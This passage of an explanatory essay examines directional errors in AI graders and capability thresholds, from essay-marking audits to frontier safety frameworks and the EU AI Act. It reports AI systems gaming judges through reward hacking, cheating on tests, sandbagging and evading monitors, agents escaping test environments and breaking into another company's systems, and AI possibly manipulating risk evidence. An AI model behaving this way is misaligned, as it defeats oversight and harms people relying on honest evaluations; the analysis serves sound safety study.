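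The essay audit is the best-controlled test of this remedy, although it does not concern safety. Twelve AI judges marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, each judge scoring every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English school essays. The main hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection, but the tests of anchoring were added later.

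The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, marked 30 points above the human reference on average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 189 points below it. Despite this 219-point spread, every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the two trained people who marked each essay differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the AI judges spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will spread more widely than two by chance, but after allowing for that, the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human markers.

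The table shows how well correction with 100 anchor essays worked on essays held back for testing. The error column gives the root-mean-square error, averaged over all the judges. The last two columns give shares of all essays, at a pass mark of 600, for Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges.

| Correction | Error in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
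| Subtract the average error | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Also stretch or shrink the scale | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Match the whole distribution of marks | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Ten anchors were enough to get most of the benefit, reducing the error to 167. But the corrected judge still misclassified 26% of essays, and according to the audit, none of the judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

Anchoring also reduced false alarms but increased misses. If we treat failing an essay as flagging a case, the harsh judge produced 56 false alarms and 1 miss per 100 essays, and the corrected judge produced 10 false alarms and 16 misses. The correction therefore lowers the total cost only if a miss costs less than about three false alarms. If a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms, the total rises from the equivalent of 76 false alarms to 330. An operator who removes a grader's harshness should set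 a new cost-based cut-off at the same time, or the correction will remove the protection against misses that the harshness happened to provide.

Subtracting one number also can't correct an error that changes along the scale. The range compression in the Portuguese marks is an example, though the audit's figures exaggerate it. An essay with a very low human mark was probably marked somewhat low by chance, so almost any second marker will look generous by comparison. The audit could check the English essays more fairly by grouping them by one person's mark and comparing the judges' marks with the other person's. Compression remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on one. An operator should therefore check the anchors at each level before choosing a single correction.

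Anchors from another task may be useless. Judges' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. Asking for one overall mark instead of five sub-scores shifted it by similar amounts, even on the same essays.

### Modelling a grader's severity

When several graders share the work and see different cases, their average ratings mix the graders' severity with the severity of their cases. The many-facet Rasch model, which Niu and colleagues applied to human raters, can separate the two for AI graders as well. With the same terms for case severity ($B_n$), the evidence a grader demands ($C_j$) and the level boundaries ($F_m$), the chance of a rating at level $k$ is

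$$P(X_{nj} = k) = \frac{\exp\sum_{m=2}^{k}(B_n - C_j - F_m)}{\sum_{l}\exp\sum_{m=2}^{l}(B_n - C_j - F_m)}$$

where the sum for level 1 is zero. Suppose a four-level scale has boundaries at −2, 0 and 2, and a case has a severity of 0.5. A grader with $C_j = 0$ rates it critical 12% of the time, and one with $C_j = -1$ does so 33% of the time. Once the model has estimated $C_j$ from many cases, the operator can work out what an average grader would have given.

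*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a related model, an ordered logistic regression that includes who graded each answer and which AI system wrote it. The model estimates the grader's severity and the systems' quality together, with a range of uncertainty for each. Researchers can add terms for answer length or for graders who favour particular systems. The worked examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in practice.

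*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* fitted such a favouritism term to real comparisons of chatbots. As a judge, GPT-4 favoured models from its own company by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 60%. The paper gives no interval for that estimate.

A severity model makes comparisons fairer when graders have rated different cases, but it adds little when they have all rated the same ones. In the essay audit, where every judge marked every essay, the model ranked the judges in the same order as their average marks did. The model also needs human labels to set its zero point. The standard version assumes that all graders discriminate equally well, so it can't correct a grader that confuses neighbouring levels.

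### Combining graders, and the errors they share

Adding graders reduces the errors that differ between them. Suppose a case deserves level $T$, all graders share a bias $b$, and grader $j$ has a further error $e_j$ of its own:

$$g_j = T + b + e_j \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_1 - g_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

A bias that all the graders share cancels out of every comparison between them. A panel can therefore agree perfectly and still be a whole level too mild, and adding another grader with the same bias won't reveal the error.

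In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, would make different mistakes from language models. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on nine human-labelled datasets. On all seven datasets that used ordered levels, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On ratings of assistant replies, for example, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between Jev and the language models but 0.31 between these graders and people.

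Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven sets. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected. Jev and all three language models also erred in the same direction, rating lower than people on six of the seven sets. A jury that took the median of several graders' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader. This is consistent with Apollo Research's results, in which averaging several judges brought modest gains at best.

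Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters may also have followed conventions that the graders' instructions left out. On some sets, the Decider did not share the low ratings, so a grader that differs from the others can still help. But an error shared by the whole panel can be found only if people label a random sample that includes cases where the panel agreed.

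### Correcting a reported rate

Sometimes nobody needs each rating to be right, only the share of serious cases. Suppose a grader flags 12% of cases. Its sensitivity, the share of serious cases it flags, is 0.80, and its specificity, the share of other cases it leaves alone, is 0.95. If $\theta$ is the true share of serious cases and $p$ the share flagged,

$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

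where $q_1$ is the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. This gives 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Among 10,000 cases, the grader flags about 750 of the 933 serious ones and about 450 of the rest. The correction repairs the rate and no individual rating, so it leaves nearly 190 serious cases unflagged.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the raw rate can err in either direction. It is too high when the true rate is below

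$$\frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)}$$

and too low above it. For this grader the turning point is 20%. If only 1% of cases are serious, it flags 5.75%, even though it misses a fifth of the serious ones. The jailbreak evaluators overstated attackers' success for the same reason.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from labelled cases, so they are uncertain too. With 100 serious and 100 non-serious labelled cases, Lee and colleagues' interval around the 9.3% runs from about 2% to 14%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most cases aren't serious and a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels would assign about 157 of the 200 to non-serious cases. That split suits estimating a rate, but not measuring misses, which requires as many serious cases as possible.

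The correction depends heavily on the denominator, $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$. If the specificity is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate moves by about 1.2 points when $J$ is 0.75 and by about 9 points when it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the correction increased the error. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the same correction was not valid for both. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but produced an interval from −64 to +53 points.

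A steadier method starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. Suppose humans label 9% of a random sample as serious, and the grader flags 11% of that sample and 12% of all traffic. The estimate is 9% plus a fraction of the one-point difference between the grader's two flag rates. For this grader the best fraction is about 0.6, which gives 9.6%. The fraction approaches zero as $J$ does, so a useless grader has no effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's biology example, this method got the direction right but overstated the gap, estimating it at about 15 points.

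Lee and colleagues prefer the first formula because it still works when the share of serious cases changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Fiedler shows what happens when those rates change. An operator who tracks one system from month to month may be able to rely on the first formula, but one who compares different systems needs fresh labels from each.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) deals with having few labels by estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range the labels support. This lowered mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

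### Checking for version changes

A correction applies to one version of a grader. The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

| Change of model | Shift in average mark | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
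| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they went in different directions, even within the Sonnet family. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' marks fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Fitting a new correction on 100 anchors removed this false decline, usually to within 13 points.

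To catch such shifts, the audit had both versions mark the same 20 essays and ran a paired test on the differences. This detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about one test in 20. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although it had been expected to stay the same while severity drifted. Even so, a check on weighted kappa alone would be slower, catching the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays, and it would not show the direction of the shift.

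This test needs no human labels, because it compares the grader only with its own earlier ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$, the number of cases is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the change from case to case. If $s$ is 0.6 of a level, 12 cases are enough to detect a shift of half a level, and 71 are needed for a fifth of a level. The operator should run the test separately for each level that triggers an action, because opposite shifts can cancel in the overall average.

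The operator also has to keep the old ratings. During the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable between the Portuguese and English essays, so anyone who had planned to rerun it later would have had no old ratings to compare with new ones. The test can't detect a change in the traffic. If users start writing in a new slang that the grader misreads, its ratings of the old cases will stay the same, and only newly labelled cases will reveal the problem.

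### How use can make the direction worse

A grader's errors can grow in one direction, even if the grader never changes, when a developer trains another system to earn good ratings from it. Harmful outputs that the grader under-rates are rewarded and become more common, while harmless outputs that it over-rates become rarer. A grader whose errors were balanced in testing can therefore err mostly toward leniency in training. Suppose one output in 1,000 is phrased in a way that makes the grader miss the harm in it, and each round of training doubles the odds of that phrasing. After ten rounds, about half of the outputs will have it.

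The experiments so far mostly concern graders of correctness or quality, but training would reward a wrong "safe" in the same way as a wrong "correct". According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a system in training can exploit a consistent false approval if it can produce whatever triggers that approval. In one case the review describes, phrases that sound like the start of an argument easily fooled a judge, and 94% of the outputs eventually became just "Thought Process:". Such tricks are easy to spot, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found a less visible form in mathematics, where the rewarded outputs were ordinary wrong solutions. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used a control experiment to trace such inflated scores to the judge's rewards rather than the training algorithm.

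A better grader delays reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and a stronger grader agreed with it on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The model trained against the stronger grader was still improving at the last checkpoint.

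The usual safeguard, which *No Free Checker* (2026) recommends for robots, is to score the trained system with additional graders that played no part in its training. If the improvement is real, both sets of scores should rise. But graders that share the training grader's errors would approve the same bad outputs, so people need to check some outputs too. The same survey argues that a statistical correction for bias has to be recalculated after each retraining, because the system's outputs have changed.

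Wahi adds test cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a warning sign. In Wahi's own tests, a system scored 47 out of 47 after finding the stored answers and 68% without access to them.

Selection has a similar effect without any training, because choosing the mildest rating creates a directional error even if the grader has none. Suppose a developer rates ten equally harmful versions of a system and releases the one with the mildest rating. If the grader's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 levels, that rating will be about 0.77 levels too mild on average. The figure is 0.28 with two versions and 1.25 with a hundred.

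Selection is still worthwhile when the versions differ. If their true severity also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chosen version looks 1.09 levels milder than average but is really only 0.54 levels milder, so the developer's claim overstates the improvement. A new rating of the chosen version, from a grader not used in the selection, gives a fairer figure.

### Is a constant error easier to repair than poor discrimination?

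Moving the boundaries between ratings can correct a grader that rates cases too high or too low by a constant amount, but not one that distinguishes poorly between cases. By this argument, operators should choose the grader that ranks cases most accurately and then correct the direction of its errors.

The essay audit offers good evidence for this. Removing an average error $b$ from a judge whose root-mean-square error is $E$ leaves an error of $\sqrt{E^2 - b^2}$. The published figures imply the last column:

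| Judge | Average error | Total error | Error after removing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 had the largest total error of the 12 judges, but after the correction it would have the smallest, so an operator who rejected it for its harshness would have lost the most accurate judge available. The audit's own rankings by weighted kappa showed no such reversal, but that test could detect only large changes.

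After correction, the errors of 11 of the 12 judges were within about 10 points of one another, and their correlations with the human marks were also nearly equal. When graders order cases about equally well, ordering gives little basis for choosing between them, and most of the difference users see comes from how severely the graders mark.

The argument also assumes that the error stays constant. Someone who had corrected Sonnet 4.5 and then switched to 4.6 without checking would have introduced a new error of 133 points, larger than the uncorrected error of eight of the 12 judges. Severity also changed with the task and the wording, and on some essay sets it differed between parts of the scale. On a safety scale, the correction matters most at the critical level, where there are the fewest anchors. Poor discrimination can sometimes be repaired, as the scored clock drawings showed.

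It is therefore better to choose a grader by how well it orders cases when the operator has anchors on both sides of every boundary that triggers an action, can keep the grader's version fixed, and tests it again after each change. A hospital that buys a triage tool, or a parent who relies on a content filter, usually can't do any of this, so they get whatever direction of error the current version has.

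## Capability thresholds and risk tiers for whole AI models

Developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. If a company rates its own new AI model too low, it may release something that helps people make biological weapons or attack power grids. If it rates the model too high, it delays a useful product and blocks harmless work. A hospital can learn from the thousands of patients its triage tool has rated, but the company makes a single decision, has only a few earlier models for comparison, and doesn't know the right answer when it decides.

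Past decisions are weak evidence of how reliable such ratings are. If a developer places five models below a threshold and later learns that all five ratings were right, its error rate could still be as high as 45%, by the formula for clean test results. Even that figure is calculated as if the five models were unrelated, although the developer probably tested them all in much the same way.

### Why tests tend to rate models too low

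A model that passes a hard test fairly has the ability the test measures, but a model that fails may still have it if the tester didn't draw it out. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, and it includes giving the model suitable tools, better instructions and more computing time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than the company puts into its tests, and concludes that the tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because Google doesn't expect anyone to work much harder at that than it does.

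Testing with too few attempts has the same effect. If a model has a 2% chance of writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) on each try, a tester who tries ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance. Repetition helps most when the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, as with an exploit. When a failure takes weeks to show, as in much laboratory work, the success rate of a single attempt is more informative.

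Lowering a model's safeguards during elicitation gives a truer picture of what it can do, but also makes the model more dangerous to run. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks during evaluations with deliberately lowered safeguards.

A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning before the model's release. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The same check would be less convincing for Astra, because OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra was acting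 on instructions in those tests, so they do not show that it sandbagged in its capability tests.

### How a grader can hide a crossed threshold

AI graders can mark capability tests, and their errors matter most when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a framework calls for action once a model completes 50% of a set of tasks, and a model's true pass rate is 52%. If the grader wrongly fails one true pass in ten and makes no other errors, the measured rate is 0.52 × 0.9 = 46.8%, and the model appears below the threshold.

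A second grader makes the same mistake but also passes one true failure in ten. That adds 0.48 × 0.1 = 4.8 points and brings the measured rate to 51.6%. The second grader is less accurate (90% against 94.8%), yet it puts the model on the correct side of the threshold. The developer therefore needs to know a grader's error rate in each direction.

Chance adds to the problem because a test has a limited number of tasks. The table shows what happens with 100 independent tasks if the developer acts at a measured pass rate of 50%, 45% or 40%. In the last two columns, the grader fails one true pass in ten.

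| Action starts at | Model at 52% missed, perfect grader | Model at 52% missed, flawed grader | Model at 42% flagged, flawed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 71% | 1% |
| 45% | 7% | 32% | 8% |
| 40% | 1% | 7% | 36% |

Moving the line to 45% only corrects for the grader's errors, and the developer would still miss the model about a third of the time. A line at 40% catches it 93% of the time, but also flags more than a third of models whose true pass rate is 42%, well short of the threshold.

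Graders may also judge the whole case for a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment of risks from misaligned AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that they could manipulate the evidence. Models from one company also tend to make the same mistakes, so Claude's approval is weaker evidence than an outside reviewer's.

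### When tests rate models too high

If the answers to a test have leaked into a model's training data, its score will be too high. With a share $c$ of the answers leaked and a true pass rate of $p$ on the other tasks, the score is

$$c + (1-c)\,p$$

A model that can solve 40% of the tasks will score 52% if it has memorized the answers to a fifth of them.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise score, but Astra can't have memorized the two unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra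 against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

Cheating inflates scores too, and METR found many cases of it when reviewing GPT-5's reasoning. But cheating can also reveal a dangerous ability. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. A score obtained that way would overstate how many tasks they could solve as intended, but the break-in was good evidence that they could hack.

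Easy tests are a more persistent problem. In its February account of its policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But knowing biology doesn't mean a model can help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

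### How developers allow for the doubt

Anthropic was uncertain whether its models had definitively passed the threshold, so it treated them as if they had. In May 2025 it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the relevant models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It calls this approach precautionary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at that time allowed a model to stay at the lower standard only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model just below a threshold would get the stricter safeguards.

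Google builds caution into the measurement by setting alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards (version 3.1 of its framework, April 2026). An alert should come early enough that the model won't reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two, a safety buffer, should therefore depend on how fast models improve. If pass rates rise by 3 points a month and the next assessment is four months away, a model at 38% today could reach a critical level of 50% by then. The flawed grader would score that model at about 34%, so the alert has to go off at about that score. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the alert has to go off at about 23%.

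After an alert, Google first takes a closer look. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test proves too easy, but it also lets the company change the threshold after a model has crossed it. A record of each change and the evidence for it would let outsiders judge whether the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level had shrunk.

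In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In August, it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that level. If "ruling out" a level means putting its probability below 5%, the cost rule implies that OpenAI considers a wrongly low rating at least 19 times as bad as a wrongly high one.

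Further tests confirmed the Astra decision within 25 days, making it one of the few that have been checked against later evidence. One confirmed case can't show how often such precaution is justified. Many precautionary ratings may never be checked this way, because the safeguards prevent the misuse that would have shown whether the model was dangerous.

When in doubt, all three companies take the stricter option, but they do so at different points. If Google publishes its alert thresholds and test results, outsiders can check its buffer more easily than a judgement that a level can't be ruled out. That judgement, however, can account for evidence that test scores don't capture. A company that used both methods would need to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, because layers of caution multiply.

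### A threshold met by expectation

The clearest recent case of a rating that may come too late involves Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Measurements of this pace lag because a benchmark score reflects research that the company finished months earlier. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows Anthropic's statements about the threshold through successive filings for its stock-market listing. In October the company warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterwards. In November it added that this had already happened.

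In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2, although according to SiliconANGLE it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, but no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

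On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both observed and expected progress. Counting expected progress allows Anthropic to act before measurements catch up. But according to Zinner, the redactions kept METR from sharing some of Anthropic's forecasts, so readers can't judge how well founded the decision was.

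### What precaution costs

Rating a model too high can delay its release and block legitimate work, even if nobody discovers the error. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and to interrupt some tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. Astra did meet the Critical threshold, so these problems didn't come from a rating error, but a model wrongly rated Critical would face the same delays and restrictions, and they would prevent less harm.

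Anthropic describes a less obvious drawback. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But Anthropic says a company that adopts safeguards because it is unsure has "a weak external case" for wider action. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold. If its cut-off is 5%, that justifies safeguards it can afford. But a government considering costly rules for a whole industry might have a cut-off of 50%. The company could help by publishing its 20% estimate along with its decision, because a government can't tell from the decision alone how likely the danger is.

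Precaution also becomes more burdensome at higher levels. Anthropic says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but it cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If the next level requires safeguards that nobody can build, a company that assigns a model the higher level whenever it is unsure will have to stop work or break its own rule.

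Partly for this reason, Anthropic changed what its thresholds require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

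This change affects the incentives behind a rating. A company that has to stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. If crossing triggers only reports and work already planned, the company can admit it more easily, but the rating also protects people less. The best arrangement would attach meaningful consequences to a high rating and have someone who doesn't face those consequences decide the rating.

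Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. With a pause like this, less depends on any single model's rating. But the pause covers only release, and models can also cause harm inside a company, as the escapes from OpenAI's test environments showed.

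### Moving thresholds and thin evidence

Critics worry that developers can change the thresholds as their models approach them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that version 3.0 abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August risk report, notes that the threshold definitions have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones.

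The wording of the threshold for AI research can change whether a model meets it. In February 2026 Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) also compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose progress without AI would now be 1.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024, and the actual pace is 2.4 times as fast. The pace has then more than doubled under the older wording, but the acceleration under the newer one is only 2.4/1.5 = 1.6, which is below the threshold.

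The newer definition is arguably better, since the threshold is meant to capture what AI contributes. But people outside the company can't easily tell a better definition from a more lenient one. A developer that changes a definition could address this by rating its current model under both the old and new versions, much as the essay audit had old and new graders mark the same essays.

A low rating can also rest on weak evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The conclusion may still have been right, but under a rule that favors caution when in doubt, weak support for a low rating is a reason to raise it.

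*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A framework that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do.

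Stelling and colleagues also criticize judging risk relative to competitors. Under Google's framework, for example, releasing a model counts as less risky if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. This is a fair way to estimate the added harm of one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

Even two careful companies could give the same model different levels. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' definitions for hacking. OpenAI's Critical level can require that a model develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Microsoft's High level covers models that give meaningful help to attackers of low to medium skill, and one part of the start-up Magic's threshold covers models that make finding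 unknown flaws at least ten times cheaper. A model could easily meet Microsoft's threshold without meeting OpenAI's. Jackson and colleagues find that many thresholds have only a weak connection to empirical evidence. They propose combining test results, expert judgement and data on attacks in a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain factors affect one another, which can update the estimated risk as evidence arrives. The result would still depend on the quality of the estimates used, but everyone could see which estimates mattered.

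Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the evidence will stay incomplete and recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with adequate margins of safety. This approach is sensible for severe and irreversible harms, as long as companies state the margin separately from the threshold.

### The European Union's presumption

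The European Union's AI Act avoids much of this uncertainty by starting from something easier to measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). For language models, a common estimate of training compute is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

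A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ and slightly exceed it. The developer can calculate this before training starts, and the result doesn't depend on elicitation, a grader or the model's effort.

The developer has to notify the European Commission, but it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission is not convinced, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Doubt about a model above the compute threshold therefore leads to the stricter tier, and the developer, which knows most about the model, has to make the case for the milder one. Anthropic's old rule worked similarly,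 except that Anthropic itself decided whether its case was good enough.

A model below the line falls in the less strict tier by default. The Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk, but someone has to show that it belongs in the stricter tier. A fixed line also becomes more lenient as training methods improve. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach a given ability, matching a model that takes $10^{25}$ operations today will take about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years, and the presumption will not cover the new model. A developer that wastes enough compute on a weak model to cross the line will still have to argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as a final rating, and regulators have to keep revising the line.

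### AI graders and legal risk tiers

The AI Act also sorts uses of AI into tiers. It prohibits some uses, places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, requires transparency about others, and leaves most alone. A company with hundreds of AI tools might want an AI grader to assign these tiers. Under-rating a tool could lead the company to skip its legal duties, while over-rating would make it pay for assessments and paperwork that the law doesn't require.

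A test of such a grader needs cases close to the legal boundaries. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that only converts their CVs into a standard format may be exempt as a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. A grader that knows the list of high-risk uses but overlooks the exemption will over-rate the second tool. If the grader instead accepts any claim of a "narrow task", it will under-rate tools whose makers describe them modestly. The test can reveal the second error by using pairs of descriptions that differ only in how modestly they present the same tool.

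The reference labels would come from lawyers, who may disagree until a regulator or court decides. Signed error can also miss mistakes here, because the tiers are not a strict scale. A high-risk tool that talks to people may also have transparency duties, so a grader that returns only one tier can get the more severe one right and still leave out a duty. The tester should therefore score each duty separately and count how often the grader omits a duty that applies or adds one that doesn't.
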